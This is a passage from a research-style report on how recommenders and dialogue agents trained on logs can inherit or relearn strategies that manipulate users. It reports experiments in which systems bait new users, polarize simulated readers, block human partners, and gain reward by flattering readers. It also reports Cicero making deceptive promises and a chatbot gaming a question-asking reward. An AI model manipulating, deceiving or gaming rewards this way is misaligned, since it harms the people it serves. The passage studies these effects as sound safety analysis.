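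Supervised regularization adds the cloning loss, multiplied by a weight β, to the reward objective. As β grows, the student's behavior, including its steering, approaches that of the clone in the previous section. Xiao and Wang tested this and several related methods on clicks from two online shops. On one data set, a model trained only to predict the next item placed the right item among its top ten 38% of the time. For deep Q-learning without a constraint, the figure was 31%. For Xiao and Wang's own learner, it was 33% without a constraint and 42% with supervised regularization.

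However, the correct item in this test is the one the user went on to click in the logs. A student could therefore score well by making better recommendations or by staying closer to whatever had shaped the logged histories. The experiment gives a good reason why engineers choose constrained methods, but it cannot distinguish between these two explanations for a high score.

The conservative penalty works on the values instead of the policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add to the training loss the term

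α · ( E_{a∼q}[Q(x, a)] − E_{a∼π}[Q(x, a)] ),

where q is the student's policy, π the logging policy and α the weight of the penalty. Minimizing this term lowers the values of actions that the student favors and raises those of actions that the source favored. Kumar and colleagues prove that the student then underestimates its own value. With unlimited data, the reduction at each step is

α · Σ_a (q(a | x) − π(a | x))² / π(a | x).

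*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this gap is zero when the student's policy equals the source's. Because the formula divides by π(a | x), the gap is especially large when the student often takes actions the source rarely took.

In the toy world, the penalty can lead the one-step learner that sees the state, the only learner that treated new users well, to show them bait. When α is 0.4 and the learner chooses the mix of items with the highest penalized value, it shows bait to 81% of new users if trained on the steering source's logs and 25% if trained on the coin flip's logs. Without the penalty, both figures are zero. The 56-point gap is inherited steering that comes entirely from the penalty, which was meant to guard against bad guesses.

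Because conservative methods preserve what the source did, good or bad, the same penalty can prevent relearning when the source behaved well. Suppose a source shows useful content 90% of the time, and a student with a discount of 0.9 must choose between showing only bait and showing only useful content. The penalized values are about 13.7 − 90α for bait and 10 − 1.1α for useful content, so any α above about 0.04 keeps the student on useful content.

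How strongly they do so in practice depends on the data and on α. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that, on simulated walking and running tasks with a mix of expert and random records, Kumar and colleagues' method did worse as the random share rose. A pull toward the average of the logs would produce this result. The result also suggests that adding a batch of random recommendations to an engagement optimizer's logs would shift a conservative student only partway. Levine and colleagues warn that with small data sets the penalty can set the values of rarely logged actions too low, and in the steering source's logs the rarely logged action is recommending useful content.

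### Steering that nobody logged

A student that stays within the logs can still learn plans that don't appear in them by combining parts of plans that do. Researchers call this stitching. Levine and colleagues give the example of a cooking robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and can therefore make one with onions and carrots. A student can assemble steering in the same way, from steps that appear in different logs.

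Suppose a company pools the logs of two feeds, both with sessions of three steps. The first feed serves new users. It usually shows them only useful content, for a total reward of 3. Occasionally it starts with one item of bait and then shows useful content, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.1. Judging by this feed's logs alone, bait reduces the total reward. The second feed serves people who were already hooked by another service. It shows them the bait they respond to, for a total reward of 4.5.

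No session in the pooled logs shows a new user becoming hooked and staying hooked, so an auditor who read the sessions looking for a steering strategy to remove would find none. But one feed's logs show that bait hooks new users, and the other's show how much reward hooked users generate. A student that evaluates total reward over whole sessions combines the two, finds that bait throughout earns 0.2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.2, and opens with bait. A support constraint with a low threshold does not stop it, because each step of the plan appears somewhere in the logs.

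### Asking for a high total

Return conditioning avoids estimating values. With R for the total reward that followed a logged action, its loss is

− Σ_t log q(a_t | x_t, R_t).

This is the cloning loss with one extra input. Nothing in it pays the student for engagement. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data, an operator who requests a total of R gets the policy

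q(a | x, R) = π(a | x) · P(R | x, a) / P(R | x),

where the P terms are frequencies under the logging policy. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the same formula for rewards that vary continuously. The student starts from the source's probabilities and multiplies each by how much more often the requested total followed that action than it followed the source's choices in general. Long-horizon selection enters through this fraction, because R adds up rewards from many later steps.

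The same trained model can steer or not, depending on the total reward the operator asks for after training. In three-step sessions from the coin flip, starting with a new user, there are eight equally likely sequences, and only bait three times in a row reaches 3.2. A quarter of the sessions that open with bait reach that total, compared with an eighth of all sessions, so the fraction is 2 and asking for 3.2 raises the probability of opening with bait from 0.5 to 1. If the operator asks for 3 instead, the probability of bait falls to zero, because only useful content at every step gives that total.

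A cruder method keeps only the highest-earning sessions and trains a student to imitate them. The student's behavior can then depend heavily on which source produced the logs. If engineers keep the top quarter of three-step sessions from each source, half of the coin flip's sessions begin with bait and half with useful content, while all of the steering source's sessions begin with bait. If they keep only the top eighth, both students always open with bait. A team that filters its chatbot transcripts for the longest conversations before ordinary supervised training is selecting sessions in the same way, whatever horizon the training loss appears to have.

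Brandfonbrener and colleagues also establish when the operator gets what was requested. For rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, they make three assumptions:

- Coverage: from every starting context, the requested total occurs in the logs with probability at least c.
- Near-determinism: in any context, an action leads to its usual reward and usual next context, except with probability at most ε.
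- Consistency: after each step, the operator subtracts the reward already received from the request.

The student's expected total then falls short of the request by at most

ε(1/c + 2)H²,

where H is the number of steps. The toy world is deterministic, so ε is zero and the student delivers exactly what the operator asks for.

People are much less predictable, so asking for a high total favors actions that sometimes get lucky. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between an action that reliably gives a reward slightly below 1 and a gamble that rarely gives 1 and otherwise gives 0. A student asked for 1 always gambles, because the reliable action never produced exactly 1. A recommender could similarly favor items that occasionally set off a binge but usually bore people.

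Hidden differences between users cause a similar problem. Suppose the source showed celebrity quarrels mainly to people who would have come back every day anyway. High totals would then follow quarrels in the logs. A student that cannot tell these people from other users would show quarrels to everyone when asked for a high total. It would have inherited this habit from the source, and the habit would look like steering even if quarrels had never changed anyone.

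The source also matters because of the coverage condition. Over 30 steps, the all-bait sequence has a probability of about one in a billion under the coin flip and about 4% under the source that shows bait 90% of the time. In practice, a company would never see the sequence in the random logs but would find many examples in the steering source's logs. Offline RL needs only the individual steps, not whole sequences, so it could work out the plan from either set. Over long horizons, then, return conditioning depends on a steering source in a way that offline RL does not.

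Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran an experiment with the same structure. They logged a point moving at random on a plane, with a bias toward one corner. It earned 1 for each step in a central goal area and lost 1 for each step in a surrounding ring. Paths that reached the goal usually lost more in the ring than they gained in the goal area, so totals above zero were very rare. Return-conditioned students never learned to get a total above zero. When the reward instead rose gradually toward the goal, they did well, though not as well as a value-based method. Hooking a new user likewise lowers engagement before raising it, and the longer the initial loss lasts, the fewer logged histories will show the gain.

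Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that plain return conditioning cannot stitch either. In the pooled logs of the two feeds, no session with a new user earned more than 3, and every session that earned 3 used only useful content. A student asked for 3 therefore shows new users only useful content. A newer method may remove this protection. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed request with the highest total reward in the logs from the current context onward, updated at every step. They prove that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the logs support, which previously required value-based methods. A student trained this way should therefore find the bait plan too.

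An operator could also ask for more engagement than any user ever gave. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested requests beyond the logged range on a simulated walker. A simple network that had to combine the request with the current state could perform much worse. A transformer that received the request as a separate input performed steadily, apparently because it could ignore the request. When they merged the two inputs, the transformer's performance dropped too. On this evidence, an extreme request is more likely to worsen a student's performance or have no effect than to make it steer harder than anything in its logs.

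Asking a model to stay within a limit is no more dependable. Wachi and colleagues examined models that take a limit on some safety penalty alongside the reward. The models exceeded the limit on some tasks and stayed far below it on others. A developer who asked for high engagement and few complaints would still need to measure both.

### What the horizon does to the incentive

In the toy world, lengthening the horizon turns a harmless learner into one that hooks people. Some researchers have argued that short horizons are safer, while others have pointed to influence that is optimal only for a system with a short horizon. Carroll et al. (2024) reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon, any of which may apply to a given kind of influence.

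A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten steps to talk someone into a belief, a model trained in five-step episodes can never complete the plan during training, so training cannot reinforce the whole plan. This limit is weaker for a model trained on logs, because the logs may show an earlier system with a longer horizon carrying out all ten steps.

A longer horizon can also make influencing users worth an initial loss of reward. In the toy world, the system can bait users at any horizon, but baiting earns more reward only if the horizon is at least three steps or the discount factor is at least about 0.62. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases in which a person can be in one of two states of mind, the system's actions have predictable effects, and the change from one state to the other cannot be reversed. If the average reward per step after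 the change is higher than the best the system can earn without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough. The size of the initial loss affects only how long the horizon must be. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the toy world, where hooked users can recover, but baiting is optimal at long horizons there for the same reason, since the system averages 1.5 per step with it and at most 1 without it.

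The remaining effect is the opposite, because a longer horizon can reveal that influence reduces later rewards. Suppose bait is clickbait, which earns a reward of 1.2 with a new user but leaves the user distrustful. At the next step, useful content earns only 0.6 and bait 0.5. A one-step learner shows clickbait to every new user. It then does best by winning the user back with useful content, after which it shows clickbait again, for an average of 0.9 per step. A learner with a discount above 0.5 learns that showing useful content throughout is better. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

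If a catalogue held both kinds of bait and they did not interact, a learner that sees the state and has a discount between 0.5 and 0.62 would start new users on neither. This gap is due to the payoffs chosen here. With slightly different payoffs, the ranges of discounts that lead to each kind of bait would overlap, and every discount would lead to one kind or the other.

A system that looks only one step ahead is also rewarded for influencing people if the reward is measured after the influence has taken effect. In the 2024 paper's example, Bob's first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100 if he rates it as the person he was beforehand, but 100 if he rates it afterwards, as a believer. With the later rating, the system has an incentive to show it to him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences resembles this case, because people judge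 a reply after reading it. A model can then earn a higher reward within a single step by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or leaving out information.

A learner can also optimize for outcomes further ahead than the number of steps in its loss suggests. Spotify's podcast score predicts listening over 60 days, so a learner that maximizes it optimizes over that whole period, even if it picks shows one at a time.

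## Experiments with simulated users

In a simulation, the experimenter knows what every user wants at each moment and can run the same users again under a different recommender, neither of which is possible on a live service. But somebody has to write the rules for how users change, and those rules determine much of what results the simulation can produce.

### A one-step learner with far-sighted habits

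Besides the predictor with two random targets described earlier, Krueger and colleagues tested short-sighted learners on a game adapted from the prisoner's dilemma, in which a program plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Payoff for defecting now | Payoff for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current payoff by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, much as bait lowers engagement with a new user at first and raises it later. A program that counts only the immediate payoff should always defect, which gets it −0.5 per step, while steady cooperation would get it 0.

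Plain one-step learners did defect. But under population-based training with large populations and frequent copying, programs often cooperated, even though each still trained only on the immediate payoff. This is partly because copying responds to results over a longer stretch than training does. However, programs also cooperated when copying happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a program that cooperates now probably cooperated just before too, so the payoff used in the copying step tends to include the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

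To isolate the correlation, they dropped the population and ran a single Q-learning program that had a discount of zero and moved randomly 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time. The program could not see its previous move, so it kept one average payoff for each action. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the program tends to repeat its previous move, so cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection mostly follows defection and loses 0.5. This is the confounding described in the previous section, with the program's own habits in place of the source. In the runs where cooperation lasted, both averages stayed near −0.07.

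To get cooperation, Krueger and colleagues gave the program one invented memory of a bad defection and started the game as though it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect, and even with it, only 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation. Where cooperation did take hold, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. So a one-step learner can get stuck in a habit that looks far-sighted. A student trained on logs may not need such a start, since its source's habits can supply the correlation.

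### Context swapping and a simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, in which several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and change places as often as every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next. Swapping reduced cooperation under population-based training to nearly the level of plain training, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and copying at every step. The Q-learning program never settled into cooperation with swapping.

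Companies face a similar choice when they compare two versions of a feed. If each user stays with one version for a month, the later engagement that comes from hooking people counts only toward the version that hooked them. If the company picks the version at random for every impression, as ZOZOTOWN did with its two policies, that engagement counts toward both versions, so the comparison rewards hooking much less.

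However, swapping did not work in a more realistic setting, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users then become more interested in whatever topic was at the top, and the more a type of user likes the top article, the more often users of that type return. The recommender is a small network trained only to predict the click, so it resembles the next-item predictor in this report's opening example. Population-based training ran 20 such networks and selected for accuracy every ten steps.

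With this selection, the networks became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. A better recommender might change people more just by being better, so Krueger and colleagues compared networks of equal accuracy. The selected networks changed the audience more than the plain ones did when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Selection for accurate prediction therefore favored networks that made their users easier to predict, although neither the loss nor the selection included return visits. The pattern held only if the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

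Context swapping had no clear effect on how fast or how far the audience shifted under selection. Without selection, it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the copies of the news service had drifted apart, so what a network learned in one was wrong for the next. Picking a version again for each impression would avoid that problem, because all versions would share one audience. Krueger and colleagues did not test this.

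### A recommender that learned to polarize

The learners in those tests were supposed to be short-sighted. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) instead gave a recommender a long horizon and examined the plan it found. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. It can see how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked, but not the user's opinions.

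The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click. For example, the "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the other kinds. When a left- or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking articles from their own side rises by a random factor, to at most 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on social media research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarized.

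The researchers used a simple form of Q-learning that stores a separate value for every situation, because it provably converges to the best policy, and set the discount factor to 0.999. They then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 sessions with each user. For most of the first quarter of a session, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles to identify their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. For the rest of the session it showed mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped, and on four new users who were not part of its training.

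The plan works for the same reason that bait works in the toy world. Suppose each opposing article raises the strong left user's chance of clicking left-wing articles by a fifth. Four of them raise it from 40% to the cap. Four opposing articles followed by 26 left-wing ones then get an average of 0.4 + 19.5 = 19.9 clicks, compared with 12 for 30 left-wing articles.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. They judged whether this happened from the pattern of recommendations. The centrist user serves as a partial control because the polarizing rule does not apply to centrists, and the recommender simply followed that user's existing tastes.

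They also found that a crude policy earned about as much as the recommender. It recommended at random for the first ten steps, then stuck with the source that had the best click rate. They conclude that the recommender converged on tampering even though other policies with similar rewards do not exploit it. But ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, and under the fifth-per-article assumption, three would already lift a strong left user from 40% to 69%. The crude policy therefore polarizes people as a side effect, like the coin flip that hooks half its users in the toy world, so its earnings do not show what a policy without any influence could earn.

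### Steering relearned from random logs

All of these recommenders learned by interacting with users. Carroll and colleagues also trained one from logs in their 2022 paper on preference shifts. In their simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle, and a user engages more with an item the closer its direction is to the user's taste. The recommender picks a mix of items and the user chooses one. Users then drift toward tastes they expect the next feed to satisfy, and they base that expectation on what was most common in the current feed.

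All users start near 130 degrees. They choose less erratically around 80 and 270 degrees, which makes them easier to please there, especially near 270. When shown random items, most drift toward 80 degrees. A recommender with a long horizon therefore gains by moving them toward 270 degrees instead.

The table gives average totals per session, all measured on the true simulated users. The middle score column gives the engagement the chosen items would have earned if users had kept their initial tastes. The last column gives the same quantity for the tastes users would have developed under a random recommender.

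| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, trained on true users | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, trained on true users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, trained from logs | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| One-step, trained on true users, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, trained on true users, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
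| Long-horizon, trained from logs, penalized | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 |

The long-horizon recommender trained on true users got the most engagement, but with items that those users would originally have found worthless on average. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, but not as far.

To train a version of the recommender from logs, Carroll and colleagues recorded 10,000 sessions of ten steps each. In half of them, the recommender chose a themed mix of items at random at every step. In the other half, it showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time and a random themed mix otherwise. They trained a network on 7,500 of these sessions to predict each user's next choice and the taste behind it, then trained the recommender entirely on users generated by this network. With the true users, this version got less engagement than the version trained on them directly, but its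 recommendations scored even lower when judged by the users' initial tastes.

This is relearning, because the logs contained no steering to copy. They all came from random or nearly random recommenders, which did not pursue engagement. But the logs recorded what users chose after seeing each mix of items, and from this the network learned how users' tastes change. The search for long-run engagement then found a sequence of mixes that exploits those changes. It is unknown how much more steering would have resulted if the logs had come from a recommender that steered users.

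Carroll and colleagues gave the network the rule connecting a user's taste to the probability of each choice, which real logs don't contain. The network's predictions worsened only a little when this rule was somewhat wrong, but more when it was badly wrong.

A company could also use such a network to check a new recommender before launch, but in this simulation the check was too lenient. The network estimated that the unpenalized recommender trained from logs would score 1.48 by the tastes users would have had under random items, but the true score was −1.83. By users' initial tastes, it estimated −0.80, and the true score was −1.24. One likely reason is that ten mostly random steps seldom move users as far as the unpenalized recommender does, so the network had to extrapolate their behavior. It still correctly ranked the penalized recommenders above the unpenalized ones.

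### What the penalty changed

The penalized recommenders maximize a sum of three terms. If x is the item a user chooses and u the user's current taste, the score for one step is

x · u + x · u₀ + x · u_random,

where u₀ is the taste the user started with and u_random the taste the user would have had by then under random items. Changing the user raises only the first term. A recommender that drags someone to 270 degrees and then serves them well there loses on the other two.

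When the recommender was trained from logs, the penalty cut engagement by 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48, and raised the score by initial tastes from −1.24 to 5.61. When it was trained on true users, the penalty cut engagement by 30%. The penalty also reversed the effect of the horizon. Without it, the one-step recommender had a higher total across the three scores than the long-horizon one, 9.69 to 6.33. With it, the long-horizon recommender had the higher total, 16.05 to 12.90. The short horizon limited both the harm from the unpenalized objective and the benefit of the penalized one.

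Some of the improvement follows from the setup, since the penalized recommenders trained to maximize the same sum that serves as the grade. The sum also doesn't measure what is good for people. Someone who comes to love jazz through good recommendations has moved away from their initial tastes, and the penalty counts this against the recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. They treat the two reference points as a cautious list of changes that are probably safe and expect the list to leave out harmless ones.

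The choice of u₀ matters a great deal when a new model replaces an engagement optimizer. Carroll and colleagues warn that existing users may already be affected by earlier recommenders, and they train another network to infer a user's initial tastes from later behavior. But it can infer tastes only as far back as the records go. If the old feed had hooked people before the logs began, their "initial" tastes would be the ones that feed gave them, and penalizing the new model for departing from those tastes would help preserve the old feed's steering.

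### Recommenders that retrain on their own data

Simulations since 2025 have mostly studied recommenders that repeatedly retrain on data they helped to shape. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated users with language models instead of hand-written rules. Each simulated shopper has a profile drawn from a real Amazon customer's purchases, remembers its recent choices and occasionally revises its profile. In each of 15 cycles, every shopper picks one item from a recommended list, and the recommender retrains on the extended histories. The simulations used 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games.

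Yang and colleagues compared two conventional recommenders, which score items one by one, with two generative ones, which generate each recommended item as a sequence of codes. The generative ones generally kept each shopper's recommendations more varied and were slower to make different shoppers' lists alike. But they still used a narrower set of codes over time, particularly when the codes were based on which items the same people buy. Larger models kept more of the niche items accessible.

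The data did not come from an engagement optimizer, and no loss in the loop measured return visits. So narrowing can occur without a steering source, but it counts as steering only if it also raises the system's measured success.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such a simulation can mislead. Its simulated users take an item from the recommender with a fixed probability and otherwise choose for themselves, mostly among items that are popular or that they have bought before. The researchers fitted the model to purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and to the listening of 366 Last.fm users, and retrained each recommender at regular intervals. When they followed users over time, variety fell under every recommender, but at the end of a run, users who relied more on recommendations could still appear to consume more varied items.

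How much users relied on recommendations affected the initial variety of their consumption more than the later trend. This suggests that the rules for users' own choices, which also favor familiar and popular items, may cause part of the decline in variety. A decline during a run is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the recommender caused it.

*EchoTrace* (2026) varies the share of training data that comes from the recommender itself. At a setting of 0.5, half of the interactions added in each round come from a language-model recommender and half from what real users did in that period. This gives good control over the data, but the real users' behavior was recorded beforehand, so the recommender can't affect it. The design is therefore better suited to studying how the model changes than how people do. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025) simulates users who can become addicted, meaning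 that they stop following the policy that would be best for them. Its recommender learns which content to show from the users' responses, not from an earlier system's logs.

### What invented users can establish

A single simulation is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. The Q-learning result showed that a discount of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior, and the 2022 experiment by Carroll and colleagues showed that logs from a random recommender don't guarantee a harmless student. Simulations are also good for comparing training methods, because the users are identical in each run, and for testing audit tools, because the true values are known. For example, no field study could have revealed that the network's estimate of 1.48 should have been −1.83.

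These experiments provide much less evidence about how often or how strongly real systems steer. Krueger and colleagues stress that they designed their simulation so that the news service changes its audience, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift tastes. The simulated users are also unusually patient. Those in the polarization experiment sit through all 30 recommendations however dull they find them, and those on the circle must choose something from every list. A real user who sees a week of unwelcome articles may leave for good, which would make the early loss from steering much larger. Only the news service lets dissatisfied users drift away, and their departures helped the recommender because the remaining audience was easier to predict.

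A simulation's results depend on the form of the rules for user choice as well as the numbers in them. Barlacchi and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing one model of user choice with another significantly changed the predicted diversity. Users simulated by a language model don't need a hand-written rule, but their behavior depends on what the model has learned about shoppers, which also needs checking against real people.

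### The missing experiment

None of these simulations trains a clone or a one-step model on the logs of a recommender that steers and then runs it on new users. No other published simulation appears to have done so either. The experiment would need little computing power, since Carroll and colleagues trained each recommender in less than half an hour on a laptop. Kasirzadeh and Evans have also published their code and a trained recommender that polarizes.

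That recommender's choice at each step depends only on the counts of articles shown and clicked. The theory therefore predicts that a clone given the same counts will learn, without any reward, to probe, polarize and then satisfy new users much as the source does. A one-step learner trained to maximize clicks should not learn this strategy, because a left-wing user always finds a right-wing article less attractive than a left-wing one, both before and after polarization. The learner would show opposing articles only until it had identified the user's side.

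The second prediction depends on the logs containing some variety. If the source always made the same choice in the same situation, its logs would contain no left-wing articles in the situations where it showed right-wing ones, and the one-step learner would have to guess how well left-wing articles would have done. A learner held close to the source's choices might then keep polarizing users even when other articles would do better. Whichever student took over, users whom the old recommender had already polarized would stay polarized, because the simulation has no rule that reverses polarization.

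## Experiments with people and models trained on recorded interaction

Tests with people avoid the main weakness of simulations, because nobody has to write the rules for how users change. But most of these tests lasted only minutes, and none rewarded a system for bringing people back. The clearest results come from a cooking game.

### Influencing a cooking partner

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a small kitchen. The players put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it.

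The logs contained only people playing with people. In 20 games of 1,200 steps each, both players pursued the standard score, which counts every soup equally. In five more games of the same length, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing.

The researchers then changed the goal by recalculating the rewards in the old logs under new rules, which required no new games. In one kitchen, a soup now counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. A company could do the same after deciding that return visits matter more than clicks. A student can therefore learn from old logs to pursue a goal that their source never had, as long as the logs record the relevant outcome.

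The student used the conservative method of Kumar and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.99. Hong and colleagues compared it with a clone trained on all the games, a clone trained on the ten highest-scoring games, and an agent that had learned by playing with other agents in a simulator. Ten people then played with the agents, with 30 games of 400 steps for each method in each kitchen. Offline RL scored highest throughout, on both the standard goal and the new ones. The clones could not play better than the people in the logs, who often divided the work badly and had been playing for a different score.

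In the kitchen where the partner's deliveries counted double, the offline RL agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner and go to fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped the onion they were carrying, took the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that this maneuver never occurs in the logs. The logs do contain parts of it, such as a player picking up a plate by mistake and setting it on a counter. Offline RL can join such parts, as described earlier. Because a soup served by the partner earns double, a partner holding a plate is valuable, and so is a plate within the partner's reach. The conservative penalty did not prevent the new behavior.

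Teams also earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign of improving coordination. This is weak evidence, because the first soup takes time to cook however well the players coordinate.

### A partner whose plans change

The second study used kitchens in which players could block each other's way, and tomato soups again counted double. Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games between people in each kitchen. One player knew about the tomato bonus, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed players to try to influence their partners, so these logs, unlike the first set, contain attempts at steering.

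The new agent also had a small network that read the last four game states and summarized the partner's current strategy in eight numbers. The network learned to produce this summary by predicting the partner's next action. The agent chose its actions based on the current state and the summary. It learned to stand between its partner and the onions, but only while the partner seemed to be heading for them. Once the partner turned to the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work.

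This agent scored highest with the same ten people. An agent that received the recent history without the separate prediction task scored somewhat lower. Both did far better than the clone and a standard offline RL agent, which received only the current state. Offline RL in the toy world likewise relearned steering only if it could observe the user's state.

A better score could mean that the agent cooked better, so Hong and colleagues also paired every agent with a scripted partner that always picked up onions, whatever the agent did. All the methods scored about the same with this partner, which means the advantage with people came from changes in what the people did. This is the strongest evidence in either study that a student trained only on logs influenced its users. The control does not show that the influence lasted, since someone who switches to tomatoes because an agent is blocking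 the onions may return to onions in the next game.

The first study shows the difference between cloning and offline RL most clearly. A clone can reproduce only the steering in its data, and those logs contained no successful steering toward the new goals. Offline RL still learned to influence people, so its steering was relearned rather than inherited.

The studies are less informative about inheritance. The clone in the second study was trained on logs that included attempts at influence and still did poorly, but it saw only the current state, so it had little basis for learning when to block and when to stop. Hong and colleagues also did not train a clone on games played by their own plate-placing agent, a test that would have been closer to the situation of a company replacing an engagement optimizer.

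### Cicero, an imitator directed by a planner

Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, had to influence people by talking to them. The game's seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their promises aren't binding. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained Cicero's language model to imitate the messages in 40,408 games between people.

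To go beyond imitation, Cicero's developers labeled each training message with the moves its sender seemed to be arranging. During play, a separate planner predicted what the other players would do and chose moves that would serve Cicero well, and the language model wrote messages to match. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score over 40 online games of Diplomacy, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents.

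Persuasion contributed little to this success. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games with people, and Cicero won 20. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the other player followed it and had not already planned to. By this measure, people persuaded each other with 21.1% of their suggestions, and Cicero persuaded people with 10.9%. In games among copies of Cicero, the most useful kind of messaging gained only about 0.2 supply centers (the game's points) over random messages, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

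A model that imitated human negotiators wrote much as they did but persuaded people about half as often. Distrust may explain part of the gap, because the players knew that bots were taking part and could usually identify them.

Cicero also said things that its planner had no reason to request. Bakhtin and colleagues tied its messages to the moves it intended and described it as largely honest. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this with examples of promises that Cicero never meant to keep, and of a girlfriend it invented after a ten-minute outage. The girlfriend story most likely came from imitating people's messages, since the planner chose only moves. The broken promises could have come from either the planner or the imitation. They were not especially frequent by Wongkamjan and colleagues' count, which found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's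 messages to each other, though only about half of the cases their detector flagged were real.

The same design could optimize for engagement. A company could train a language model to imitate conversations that contain no steering, then add a planner that optimizes for return visits. The language model would inherit no steering from its training data, but the complete system could still steer users.

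### Chatbots that learned from users' reactions

Researchers trained chatbots on logged reactions well before Cicero. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) used 14,232 logged exchanges, with rewards for signs of a good conversation, including length.

In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the approach with more data. They let people chat online with a varied set of small chatbots and kept 45,179 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. To choose rewards, they looked for features that were more common in replies users had voted up. They did not reward conversation length, which failed this test, but they did reward replies that drew laughter or positive sentiment from users.

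An unconstrained Q-learning student exploited a reward for asking questions by producing nothing else. Other students were penalized for departing from a language model trained on film dialogue and Reddit conversations. Eighty crowd workers chatted with the bots for at least six turns each and rated them. One column of the table gives the sum of five ratings on seven-point scales, and the other two give standardized scores, where zero is average.

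| Model | Total rating | Users' votes | Rewarded reactions from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised language model | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Unconstrained Q-learning | 8.70 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Constrained Q-learning | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Constrained, with a softer value estimate | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The constrained students drew more of the rewarded reactions than the supervised model, but people rated them lower. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the students became repetitive because they had settled on the narrow range of conversations that earned high rewards in the limited logs. The result shows that training on logged reactions can raise a measure of success while making the product worse. It does not show steering, since making someone laugh during a short chat need not change them. The supervised model was not a clone of the logs, so the experiment does not show how such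 a clone would have done.

*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (Sodhi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on task-oriented conversations, such as customer service and ticket booking. The reward measured how closely a reply resembled the one a human agent had written. Five annotators rated 100 replies from 1 to 3 for similarity to the human's. A model conditioned on return scored 2.36, a model trained to imitate only the highest-reward replies scored 2.27, and a model trained to imitate all the replies scored 1.98.

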